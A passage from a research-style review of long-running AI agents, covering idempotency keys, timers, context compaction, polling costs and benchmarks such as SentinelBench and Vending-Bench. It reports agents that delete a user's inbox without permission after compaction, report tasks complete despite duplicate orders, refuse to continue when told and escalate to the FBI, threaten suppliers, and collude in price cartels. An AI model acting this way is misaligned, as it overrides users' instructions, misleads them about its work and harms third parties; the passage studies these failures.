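Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent such duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. An agent that waits an hour, finds no order and then reorders will get two deliveries if the first request takes two hours to go through. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given label at most once, so repeating it with the same label is harmless. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second.

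The key must therefore also survive if the agent is to resume after a crash. If the agent creates a new key on Friday, the supplier will treat Monday's order and Friday's repeat as separate orders. In 90% of the runs where Li found a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, so the owner may not learn about the duplicate from the agent.

Resuming a Claude Code session also does not restart background commands or the scripts that monitor them, according to Anthropic's manual. The conversation may still contain a message that a script is watching the delivery page, so the agent could wait for a notice that will never arrive.

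### Notes and task lists

An agent can also keep what it needs in files that it reads at each wake-up. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani describes task lists and progress files as a basic pattern, and thinks a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one structured file. Such a file might list the open orders, their due dates, the supplier's promises and the idempotency key for each order. It survives the loss of the conversation and is short enough for the owner to check.

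But notes go out of date. If the supplier writes on Wednesday that the delivery will come next Tuesday, Monday's note is now wrong. An agent that adds the new date without deleting the old one will find both when it wakes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. An agent should therefore keep a due date in only one place in its notes and overwrite it when the date changes.

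### Timers and event triggers

A note about Friday's delivery is no use if nothing wakes the agent on Friday. Anthropic's manual documents several ways in which Claude Code's session timers can fail:

- If a one-off reminder comes due while the session is closed, resuming the session later does not bring the reminder back.
- A recurring task does not make up for runs it missed. If several come due while the agent is busy, it gets one turn afterwards.
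- An agent that sets its own wake-ups in a background session stops if the program is not running when the next one is due, for instance after a crash. A notice appears when the program restarts, but the user has to reply to get the agent going again.
- If the agent ends a round without setting another wake-up, Claude Code starts it once more about 20 minutes later. If it again sets none, the loop ends.

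A missed reminder can do more harm than an error message because it can go unnoticed. If the agent sets a reminder for noon on Friday to claim the refund, and the owner's computer is off from Thursday evening until Saturday, the session may come back intact on Saturday without any sign that the claim is overdue. The agent can guard against this by also writing the due date in its notes and comparing all due dates with the current time whenever it wakes up.

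If the timer runs on a server, the task no longer depends on the owner's computer. Local tasks in Anthropic's desktop app run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, but its cloud tasks run even when the computer is off. Other programs and events on GitHub, a site where developers share code, can also start cloud tasks.

An event trigger spares the agent repeated checks, but it works only if the event happens and somebody reports it. If the supplier cancels the order without sending a notice, an agent that waits only for a delivery notice will never wake. The agent therefore also needs a timer that wakes it some time after the due date.

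### Compaction

The summary from compaction can leave out something the agent still needs. Repeated checks and long correspondence cause compaction, but waiting alone does not, since a silent gap adds no text. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in the 35,037 coding sessions, and 99% of these compactions removed more than 70% of the text. In *TraceLab*, about one session in ten had at least one compaction, and those sessions had 3.7 on average.

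In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported a failure of this kind. Her OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask first (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

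Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the failure in an experiment. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction was not the only cause. In the example they print, the summary had also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

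Estimates of how much summaries lose vary widely. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Many of these conversations were stitched together from separate ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) looked at 44 real sessions with 269 user instructions, of which about 81% survived the next summary. The second figure is probably closer to what users experience, but the losses were uneven. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

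Losses can also add up over several compactions. If each summary kept 81% of the remaining instructions at random, 43% would be left after four summaries. The real loss may be smaller, because an instruction that one summary keeps may be more likely to be kept by the next.

Both studies tested instructions from users, but not promises to or from other people, such as the supplier's refund. Those promises may be just as vulnerable, because the agent can carry on with its main task without them.

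The best-supported remedy is to store such items outside the summary. When Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the instructions and attach them to the summary unchanged, over 90% survived. Another safeguard is a complete log, which lets the agent in Anthropic's hosted service reread events that are no longer in its context window. But a summary that omits a promise gives the agent no reason to check the log.

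### Waiting as a third state

Most of these mechanisms would work better if the system tracked whether an agent was waiting, and for what. Chang and colleagues argue that two states, running and finished, are not enough. If the operator treats a waiting session as running, the session occupies memory for hours without using it. Its KV cache alone can take up 11 GB. The sandbox, the isolated machine on which the agent runs code, typically adds less, with a median peak of about 0.8 GB across sessions. If the operator instead treats the session as finished and clears it away, the agent cannot resume.

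They propose that the harness mark such sessions as waiting and, where possible, record the event or deadline that will end the wait. The operator could then move the sandbox to disk, decide whether the KV cache is worth keeping, and load everything again shortly before the agent is due to resume. For the shop's order, the harness would record "delivery notice, or Friday noon", and the agent would need almost no memory until then.

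The paper's measured memory saving comes from much shorter pauses. The researchers ran a simple coding agent whose sandbox was idle while the model planned the next step. Once a model call had lasted longer than a set time, their prototype moved the sandbox out of memory, then restored it before the next tool call. This cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6 and peak use by a factor of 2.1, and added at most 0.5% to the running time. They did not test it on the production pauses. A four-day wait would free the memory for longer, but it would also leave more time for logins to expire and network connections to close, and restoring the sandbox may not fix either problem.

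Current products only partly distinguish finished agents from waiting ones. Anthropic's *Session operations*, the manual for its hosted agents, lists four statuses: idle, running, rescheduling after an error, and terminated. A session becomes idle both when it has completed its work and when it is waiting for a user's reply, so an operator cannot tell from the status alone whether there is more work to come. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes a Claude Code screen that sorts background sessions into running, needing input and done. This separates finished sessions from those waiting for the user, but a session waiting for a delivery does not fit any group well.

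Recording the reason for each wait would also let researchers distinguish an agent that is waiting for a training run from one whose user has gone home, and calculate an active share for each task rather than for each session.

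## Experiments on when agents check, wait and give up

An agent that isn't notified when a delivery arrives has to check for it and decide how often to do so. Each check costs money, but with longer gaps between checks, the goods may sit unnoticed for longer. In tests lasting minutes, agents often check far too frequently, and some stop checking before the event happens. In simulations lasting weeks, some also stay idle when work is due.

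### The best interval between checks

Suppose a wait lasts about W, each check costs c, and each unit of delay in noticing the event costs d. An agent that checks every τ makes about W/τ checks. If the event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks, the agent notices it τ/2 late on average. The expected cost is then

C(τ) = cW/τ + dτ/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, at

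τ = √(2cW/d)

For a two-day wait (2,880 minutes) in which each check costs $0.05 and each minute of delay costs $0.01, the best interval between checks is √28,800, or about 170 minutes.

| Interval | Checks | Cost of checking | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 576 | $28.80 | $0.03 | $28.83 |
| 30 minutes | 96 | $4.80 | $0.15 | $4.95 |
| 170 minutes | 17 | $0.85 | $0.85 | $1.70 |
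| 1 day | 2 | $0.10 | $7.20 | $7.30 |

The agent does not need to find the best interval exactly, because checking twice or half as often as it should raises the cost by only 25%. But checking every 5 minutes, which is 34 times as often as it should, makes the wait cost 17 times as much.

The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the length of the wait. At the same prices, the best interval for a ten-minute wait is ten minutes, so one check at the end is enough. A two-day wait is 288 times as long but needs only 17 times as many checks.

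An agent often does not know W, the length of the wait, but it can start with short intervals between checks and lengthen them. If it first checks after one minute and then doubles the interval each time, up to a maximum of three hours, it makes about 23 checks in two days. The total cost is about $2.05, not much more than the $1.70 it would pay if it knew W.

Two of the model's assumptions often fail. First, the event may not be equally likely at all times. If the supplier has promised delivery on Friday morning, checks on Wednesday are mostly wasted. Second, the harm from delay may increase suddenly. An agent that notices a late delivery after an hour may lose nothing, unless the right to a refund lapsed during that hour.

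### Checks that stay in the context

The model also uses a fixed cost per check, but checks become more expensive if the agent keeps each result in its context. If each stored result adds h to the cost of every later check, n checks cost about nc + hn²/2, so the total eventually grows with the square of the number of checks. If h is $0.001, the history adds about $0.15 to the cost of the 17 checks in the example and about $166 to the cost of the 576 checks. Compacting the context or paying a lower rate for repeated text would reduce the second figure.

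Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, measured this growth in a simulation. An agent started a remote job, waited for it to finish and reported the six-character code it returned. The researchers varied the length of the job from 10 minutes to 24 hours on a simulated clock and used the same small language model throughout. In two of the strategies, the agent checked the job every 15 simulated minutes, with its full history in one and only the current status in the other. In a third, an ordinary script watched the job and called the agent once at the end.

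| Mean tokens per task | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling with full history | 273 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Polling with current status only | 198 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Script that calls the agent once | 203 | 202 | 205 | 212 |

When the wait doubled from 12 to 24 hours, polling without a history used twice as many tokens, and polling with a history used 3.7 times as many. The script used about the same number however long the wait was. A fourth strategy kept one tool call open until the job was done. It worked for the 10-minute job but failed in every run of an hour or more, because the researchers assumed that such calls time out after 60 minutes.

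The paper is mainly about a fifth strategy, a shared task board in the harness of Corvic AI, the authors' company. An agent writes on the board, in ordinary language, what it is waiting for. When something happens, a second model reads the board and decides which agents to wake. This used about 920 tokens however long the job lasted, 4.5 times as many as the script.

Using the extra tokens means that nobody has to turn wait conditions into code. In a separate test on 300 invented boards, the second model never woke the wrong agent, but it missed 9 of the 250 events that an agent was waiting for (3.6%). A program that matched events to notes by shared words missed 132. Each board held at most seven waiting tasks, and the notes named the awaited job fairly clearly, so the miss rate may be higher on a busy board.

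### SentinelBench

The researchers fixed the checking schedule in these simulations, whereas *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents choose when to check. Its 100 tasks use ten imitation web services, including an email client, a team chat and a stock-trading site. During a task, the service plays a script of events, so emails arrive and prices move whatever the agent does. Each task lasts up to ten minutes of real time, plus a 30-second grace period.

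In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice an event and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. Another 42 also require action, such as opening each conversation to look for a file or liking a new song whose lyrics mention a subway. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out. Without those 20 tasks, an agent could do well by always reporting success just before the end.

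The researchers tested three models, each with two ways of waiting. The `sleep` tool pauses the agent for a number of seconds that the agent chooses. The `wait_for` tool takes a condition in ordinary language and a time limit. About once a second, it compares the text of the page with an earlier copy. When it finds a new change, it calls the model to judge whether the change meets the condition, so most checks need no model call. The tool returns control to the agent when the model judges that the condition is met or the time runs out.

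| Model and tool | Success, all tasks | Success, event never comes | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 75% | 95% | $0.23 | 52 s |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 68% | 70% | $1.17 | 42 s |
| GPT-4o, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | $0.13 | 23 s |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 46% | 100% | $0.29 | 49 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, `wait_for` | 48% | 95% | $0.01 | 60 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, `sleep` | 49% | 95% | $0.02 | 124 s |

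Reaction time is the time from the event to the agent's report, measured only for successful tasks. It also depends on the speed of each model's servers, so comparing the two tools for one model is safer than comparing models.

The choice of tool affected cost more than it affected success. With `sleep`, agents paused for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time or did not pause at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with `sleep`, compared with 6 with `wait_for`, and its runs with `sleep` cost five times as much. For GPT-4o and Qwen, `sleep` cost about twice as much as `wait_for`.

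GPT-5.4's overall difference of 7 points combines gains on two types of task with a loss on a third. Judging by the rates, with `wait_for` the model completed 5 more tasks where the event never comes and 6 more that only require noticing the event, but 4 fewer that require action. The loss may be because a tool that watches one page cannot detect a message inside a conversation that nobody has opened.

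High scores on the tasks without an event do not always show patience, because an agent that never notices anything also passes them. GPT-4o with `sleep` passed all 20 of these tasks but only 14% of the tasks that required action. GPT-5.4 with `sleep`, by contrast, sometimes gave up too soon. It ended the task with a message that it had checked the chats and not found the mention it was looking for. It had read the page correctly but stopped checking when it should have kept waiting.

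This mistake is easy to make because the agent loop ends as soon as the model stops calling tools. After every short sleep, the model has to decide again to continue. If the chance of stopping at each check were 1%, an agent would get through 20 checks 82% of the time and 100 checks only 37% of the time. Very short sleeps therefore increase both the cost and the risk of giving up.

### Stretching the wait from 10 to 40 minutes

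Maldaner's team also ran all 100 tasks with GPT-5.4 at a quarter of the speed, so that a task could last 40 minutes.

| GPT-5.4 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Success, `wait_for` | 75% | 69% |
| Success, `sleep` | 68% | 56% |
| Median cost, `wait_for` | $0.23 | $0.48 |
| Median cost, `sleep` | $1.17 | $4.65 |

This comes close to varying elapsed time while holding the work fixed. The instructions, events and required actions stayed the same while the gaps grew. An agent also had more time to finish after a late event, which should have made the longer version slightly easier, but both success rates fell.

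These falls are small for a test of 100 tasks. Each rate has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of 6 to 7. The 6-point fall with `wait_for` could easily be chance. The 12-point fall with `sleep` and the 13-point gap between the tools at 40 minutes are each less than two standard errors. Comparing the runs task by task would be more precise, since all the runs used the same tasks, but the paper reports only totals.

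The result for cost is much clearer. When the task became four times as long, the median cost with `sleep` also quadrupled, and one run cost $31.15. The extra checks made the agent react slightly faster, with a median reaction time of 39 seconds with `sleep` and 55 seconds with `wait_for`. Judging by the medians, the user paid an extra $4.17 to learn of the event 16 seconds sooner, which is worthwhile only if a minute of delay costs more than about $15.

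The two tools also failed in different ways at 40 minutes. Most failures with `sleep` came from agents that stopped too early, while agents using `wait_for` were slightly more likely to miss the event and run until the end. In both cases the user does not learn of the event, but a deadline timer can catch an agent that is still running.

Microsoft Research used an earlier version of the benchmark, which had longer waits, to evaluate SentinelStep, its system that adjusts the polling interval and resets the agent's context between checks. On tasks of 30 seconds or a minute, success rates were high with or without the system. At one hour, the success rate was 5.6% without SentinelStep and 33.3% with it. At two hours, the rates were 5.6% and 38.9%. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the test was probably small. Because SentinelStep changes both the timing and the context,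 it is unclear which change helped. These results also cannot be joined with the 10-minute and 40-minute results in a single curve, because the tasks and agents differed.

### Estimating the wait in advance

She and colleagues tested whether agents can predict a wait well enough to check only once, using three simulated commands for a computer cluster. Updating a program took 35 seconds on average, restarting a service 45 and enlarging the cluster 55, with random variation. The agent chose how long to sleep and then checked whether the command had finished. The test ran for 12 rounds, and the prompt listed how long the agent had slept in earlier rounds and how many checks it had needed.

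The researchers scored each round with a regret score, for which lower is better:

regret = N · exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

N is the number of checks, T_true is when the command finished, and T_confirm is when the agent found out. An agent that sleeps for 60 seconds on a 45-second command and then checks once scores exp(15/45), or 1.40. An agent that checks once too early and again at 50 seconds scores 2 · exp(5/45), or 2.24, although it found out sooner.

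The score penalizes extra checks heavily. A second check doubles it, and so does confirming the result 69% later than necessary. That delay is 31 seconds for a 45-second command, but it would be 33 hours for a two-day wait, which few users would accept to avoid a five-cent check. The score suits settings where a premature check does harm, as the prompt told the agents it would, but not ordinary polling.

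Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long sleeps and shortened them over the rounds. GPT-5.1 was close to the right durations from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which did nearly as well as adapting because all three commands usually finish within a minute. When the commands take their average time, a fixed 60-second sleep scores about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1 on the three. The same fixed sleep would fail on a command that takes an hour.

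The improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the prompt told the agents to start with a cautious guess and then cut it by 10 to 20%. A longer run with the model Kimi K2, described in the paper's appendix, shows how this can go wrong. Kimi first guessed 60 seconds for enlarging the cluster, 90 for the restart and 120 for the update, which is the reverse of the true order. It then shortened its sleeps for the restart step by step from 90 seconds to 45 and concluded that the system had become faster, although the average restart time had not changed. The history recorded how long the agent slept, not how long the command took, so Kimi mistook its own shorter sleeps for faster restarts. It next chose 40 seconds, which was less than the average restart time.

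These agents also got feedback within a minute. A shop's agent that learned from 12 four-day deliveries, one after another, would need 48 days and would have to keep its record of past delivery times through every wait and context compaction.

### Events that arrive during other work

Agents with other work to do face a different choice, because checking interrupts that work. Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated office assistant that had to write a document while emails arrived at random, about 18 in each episode of 90 time units. Urgent emails had deadlines of 5 to 15 units, and the others had deadlines of up to 35. One version of the assistant checked its inbox only after finishing a piece of writing. A second also checked every 15 units, and a third stopped writing whenever an email arrived.

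| Emails that missed their deadline | Document as one long piece | Document in shorter pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox checked between pieces | 60% | 47% |
| Inbox also checked every 15 units | 43% | 44% |
| Emails interrupt the writing | 32% | 31% |

These figures are for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 1,000 episodes per cell. A second model, Qwen3.5-Plus, gave the same ranking. The average time to a first response was about 7 units with interruptions, 10 to 11 with regular checks, and 12 to 14 with checks between pieces of writing.

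The experiment probably overstates the case against polling. The assistant checked its inbox every 15 units, which is as long as the longest deadline for an urgent email, so it was bound to miss some deadlines. Each check took only 0.1 units, so checking every 5 units would have used about 2% of the episode, but the paper does not test that interval. The simulation replayed the document from stored text at a fixed speed, so interruptions could delay the writing but not make it worse, whereas a real agent might lose track of what it was writing.

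Yakushev and colleagues let a model take in events while it was still generating. They tested this on 34 tasks in which an agent watches a computer's logs for faults such as memory leaks. An ordinary agent that read the entire log before answering was right in 21 tasks (62%). Their agent, which read and reasoned at the same time, was right in 19 (56%), but it answered after seeing on average 55% of the log and needed less than half as many passes through the model. An ordinary agent that could answer early was right in 16 (47%). With so few tasks, the ranking is uncertain. The time saved is also a matter of seconds, which is important when a server is about to crash but hardly matters when an agent is waiting four days for a parcel.

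### Whether models can tell how much time has passed

To choose a sensible interval, an agent also needs some sense of elapsed time. Wang and colleagues, who distinguished a model's active and standby states, point out that a model could use the length of its output as a rough clock while it is writing. A model on standby produces no output, so it can't measure time this way.

Models seem to make little use even of the first clue. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. The estimates of two smaller models had no significant relation to the real times. GPT-4o also overestimated when asked afterwards, putting tasks that had taken about 8 seconds at 42 seconds.

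The errors were as large on six multi-step tasks with tools, where advance estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o reported that 10-minute runs had taken 30 seconds. Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no access to their own speed. That speed depends on hardware and server load, which do not appear in the prompt.

This weakness is easy to repair for long waits, because a harness can provide the clock that the models in these tests lacked. An agent that misjudges how long its own work will take by a few minutes will also do little harm in a task that lasts four days, unless it starts the work just before a deadline.

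An agent that knows the time may still not use it well. Cheng and colleagues wrote 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a follow-up question. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. People judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement. They measured how often each model looked again when people said it should, and how often it refrained when people said it shouldn't. A model's score is the average of these two rates, so guessing gives 50%.

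Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored below 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on such cases looked more promising. An agent that resumes after four days may therefore misjudge which facts to recheck, even when it is given the correct date.

Gaia2, the simulated smartphone with a running clock, tests whether agents can act at the right moment. In one task, the agent messages some colleagues to ask who will order a taxi, and must order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved 42% of all tasks, the best overall result in the study by Froger and colleagues. According to Maldaner and colleagues, it solved none of the timing tasks, and the best model on those, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 8.5%.

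These scores depend on both how well a model plans a wait and how quickly it reasons. A model that reasons at length can miss a three-minute deadline even if it planned the wait correctly, but a few minutes of reasoning make no difference over a four-day wait. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

### From minutes to weeks

Short tests expose agents that check too often well enough, but they are unlikely to show whether an agent picks a sensible interval when it should wait several hours, or keeps to a schedule for a month. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *ReLiveGym* by replaying weeks of real news, market prices and social-media posts on a simulated clock that advances only when the agent waits. The eight tasks range from writing a daily news digest to warning of news before it moves the price on a prediction market, where people bet on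 future events.

The researchers gave agents one of three ways to wake up. An agent could sleep for a time it chose, write a program that watched for events, or manage a list of scheduled jobs. All three allow an agent to wake at any moment, so differences in the results come from how the models use them.

On two tasks that required a web browser, some agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped whole days, the opposite of the mistake agents made in SentinelBench. In one run of the daily digest task, Claude Haiku worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. Scheduled jobs made such lapses less likely on the browser tasks, probably because the agent did not have to keep choosing when to wake up.

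Scheduled jobs were not always better. In forecasting tasks, agents woke most often with scheduled jobs and kept moving their forecasts towards certainty, which left many of them confident and wrong. Frequent waking can therefore harm an agent's judgement as well as raise its costs. One agent with scheduled jobs also missed notifications because it decided on its own to wait for more comments.

Agents also tended to keep the first interval they chose. In a task about spotting popular posts on Reddit, the typical sleep changed by less than an hour from week to week. One run with the model Qwen3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while another woke every 6 hours and scored 38. In the simple cost model, doubling the best interval adds only 25% to the cost. The loss in this task was far greater, probably because a post stops being useful to report within hours. But results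 varied widely between repeated runs, so two runs are not enough to attribute the whole loss to the interval.

Starting three agents at once and accepting work only from the one with the best record so far reduced the damage from a bad first choice. On the Reddit task with the sleep tool, this raised GPT-5.6-luna's average score from 43 to 49 and Qwen3.7-plus's from 24 to 32. Costs rose by about 60% on average. The method works only if results come in during the run, as with posts whose popularity is visible within hours. There are no results to compare while a shop is waiting for its first delivery.

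Scores varied more by chance between runs of the same agent than between models or wake-up methods. Jin and colleagues ran each combination only three to six times. They also left out the most expensive models to stay within budget, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may avoid some of these failures.

Remembering to act at the right time is also hard for an agent that is busy with something else. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this over a simulated week in which agents had to carry out postponed tasks at the right cue while continuing another activity. Its F1 score falls when an agent misses a task or acts without cause. The best of eight models, GPT-5.4, reached 65.1%, and no single strategy for improving memory worked best for all of them.

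Some results from short tests should carry over to waits of days. A tool that watches without calling the model will still be cheaper than repeated short sleeps, and the savings should grow with the wait. Success rates are harder to extrapolate. On SentinelBench, the rate fell from 68% to 56% over a fourfold increase in time, which is not enough to predict the rate after four days, 576 times as long as the original tasks. The rate might keep falling with every check, or the agent might lengthen its sleeps and the rate might fall little further.

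The direct way to find out is to stretch the same tasks further on a simulated clock, but Maldaner and colleagues explain that this would be hard to add to their benchmark. Web browsers use the time to check security certificates, run animations and show how long ago a message arrived, so every part of the system would have to follow the simulated clock.

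## Simulated businesses in which the agent advances the clock

A simulated clock is much easier to add when every part of the test is a program written for it. In a simulated business, customers, suppliers and deliveries all follow one clock, which the agent moves forward by acting or by ending the day. Researchers can then run a year of trading in hours and repeat it. In early 2025, agents often lost track of a simple simulated business within simulated weeks. By late 2026, the leading agents could keep a business going for a simulated year, though none of them had to wait in real time.

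### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, released Vending-Bench in February 2025. They wanted each step to be easy, so that failures would come from the length of the run. The agent starts with $500, manages one vending machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for 10 days in a row.

Buying stock takes several steps and at least two waits:

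1. The agent uses a search engine to find popular products and nearby wholesalers.
2. It emails the wholesalers. Their replies, which GPT-4o writes using real information about each company, arrive the next day.
3. It orders by email, giving the products, the quantities, the delivery address and an account to charge.
4. A few days later the goods reach its storage room, and it receives an email about them.
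5. It tells a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to fill the machine and set the prices.

The simulation calculates each day's sales from the prices, the choice of products, the weather, the weekday and the month. Each tool call moves the clock forward. An agent with nothing left to do calls `wait_for_next_day`, and the next morning it receives the sales figures and a notice of any new mail. It can therefore wait for a four-day delivery in four calls.

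In most runs the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could save older facts in a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable database. Each run ended after at most 2,000 messages. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time.

For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task played through a chat window for five hours and covered 67 simulated days, or about 4.5 minutes per day. At that pace, a full year would take 27 hours of work, about 0.3% of the year's 8,760 hours. A single beginner gives only a rough estimate, but the task's length clearly comes more from waiting than from work.

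### Results in early 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and scored them by net worth, which is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| Selected results | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
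| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Four of the nine models finished with less than their starting $500 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in one it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked each product's stock and average sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human had not noticed.

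The runs also covered different numbers of simulated days, because the limit applied to messages. An agent that used more messages per day had fewer days in which to sell. One o3-mini run lasted 222 simulated days, while the shortest Sonnet run lasted about 18.

Tool use fell over time in all the main models, and o3-mini did little except end the day for long periods. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, removing the daily fee did not increase sales. The agent tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day, perhaps because waiting no longer cost it anything.

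### From a late delivery to a breakdown

Most breakdowns began with a mistake about a delivery. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already in storage and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The goods were not due until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery email or checking again in the afternoon, but it treated the error as a fault that somebody had to fix.

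In the shortest Sonnet run, the model also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after 10 days without sales, although the rule concerned unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts at a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as theft. When told to continue, it refused, saying that the business was dead, and the run ended 685 messages later without a recovery.

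Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its storage once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods then arrived, but Haiku did not check again. It emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one case. It declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. It then opened its inbox and eventually found that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

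The scores understate the harm from some of these failures, because only tool use moves the clock and a model that stops using tools pays no more fees. Sonnet's lowest score, $476, is therefore close to the starting sum, and it matches the balance the model reported after closing its business. In a real shop, the rent would fall due and the stock would go stale even if the agent stopped responding.

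### Whether a full context window caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not fully explain why agents broke down. They compared the average day on which each model's sales stopped with the average day on which its history first filled the 30,000-token window. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.17. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before.

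The correlation is weak evidence. It is low only because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to 0.81. A high figure wouldn't prove much either, since an agent that sends few messages a day will fill its window late and may also run into trouble late. The individual gaps are more informative but mixed. For three Gemini models, sales stopped within a week after the window filled, while for Sonnet and o3-mini the gap was more than a month.

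The timing of the deliveries is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Sonnet's window took 51 days to fill on average, so at that pace it held about seven weeks of history. An order from the previous week was still in the window when the model misjudged it. Losing older facts, such as a supplier's account details, could still have contributed to some failures. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse.

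### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, gives every model a simulated year unless it goes bankrupt. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but the score is now the bank balance at the end. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms of a deal. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

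The agents need the notes because a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, reports that the harness automatically trims the history when it exceeds the context limit of 69,000 tokens.

Andon Labs usually reports the average of five runs per model. On its September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,515. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

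| Selected models | Balance after a simulated year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |

Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the results of the best models up to September, and it rises by $822 a month. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, though this is not the score of an actual player. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about 26% of that. At $822 a month, the record would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but the trend may not stay linear.

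In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for customers. They may trade with each other, but each is scored alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games between the three models. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, less than the $14,428 it made on its own. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. The Arena can also reveal conduct, such as collusion between agents, that a single-agent test cannot. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

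### Coherence or bargaining

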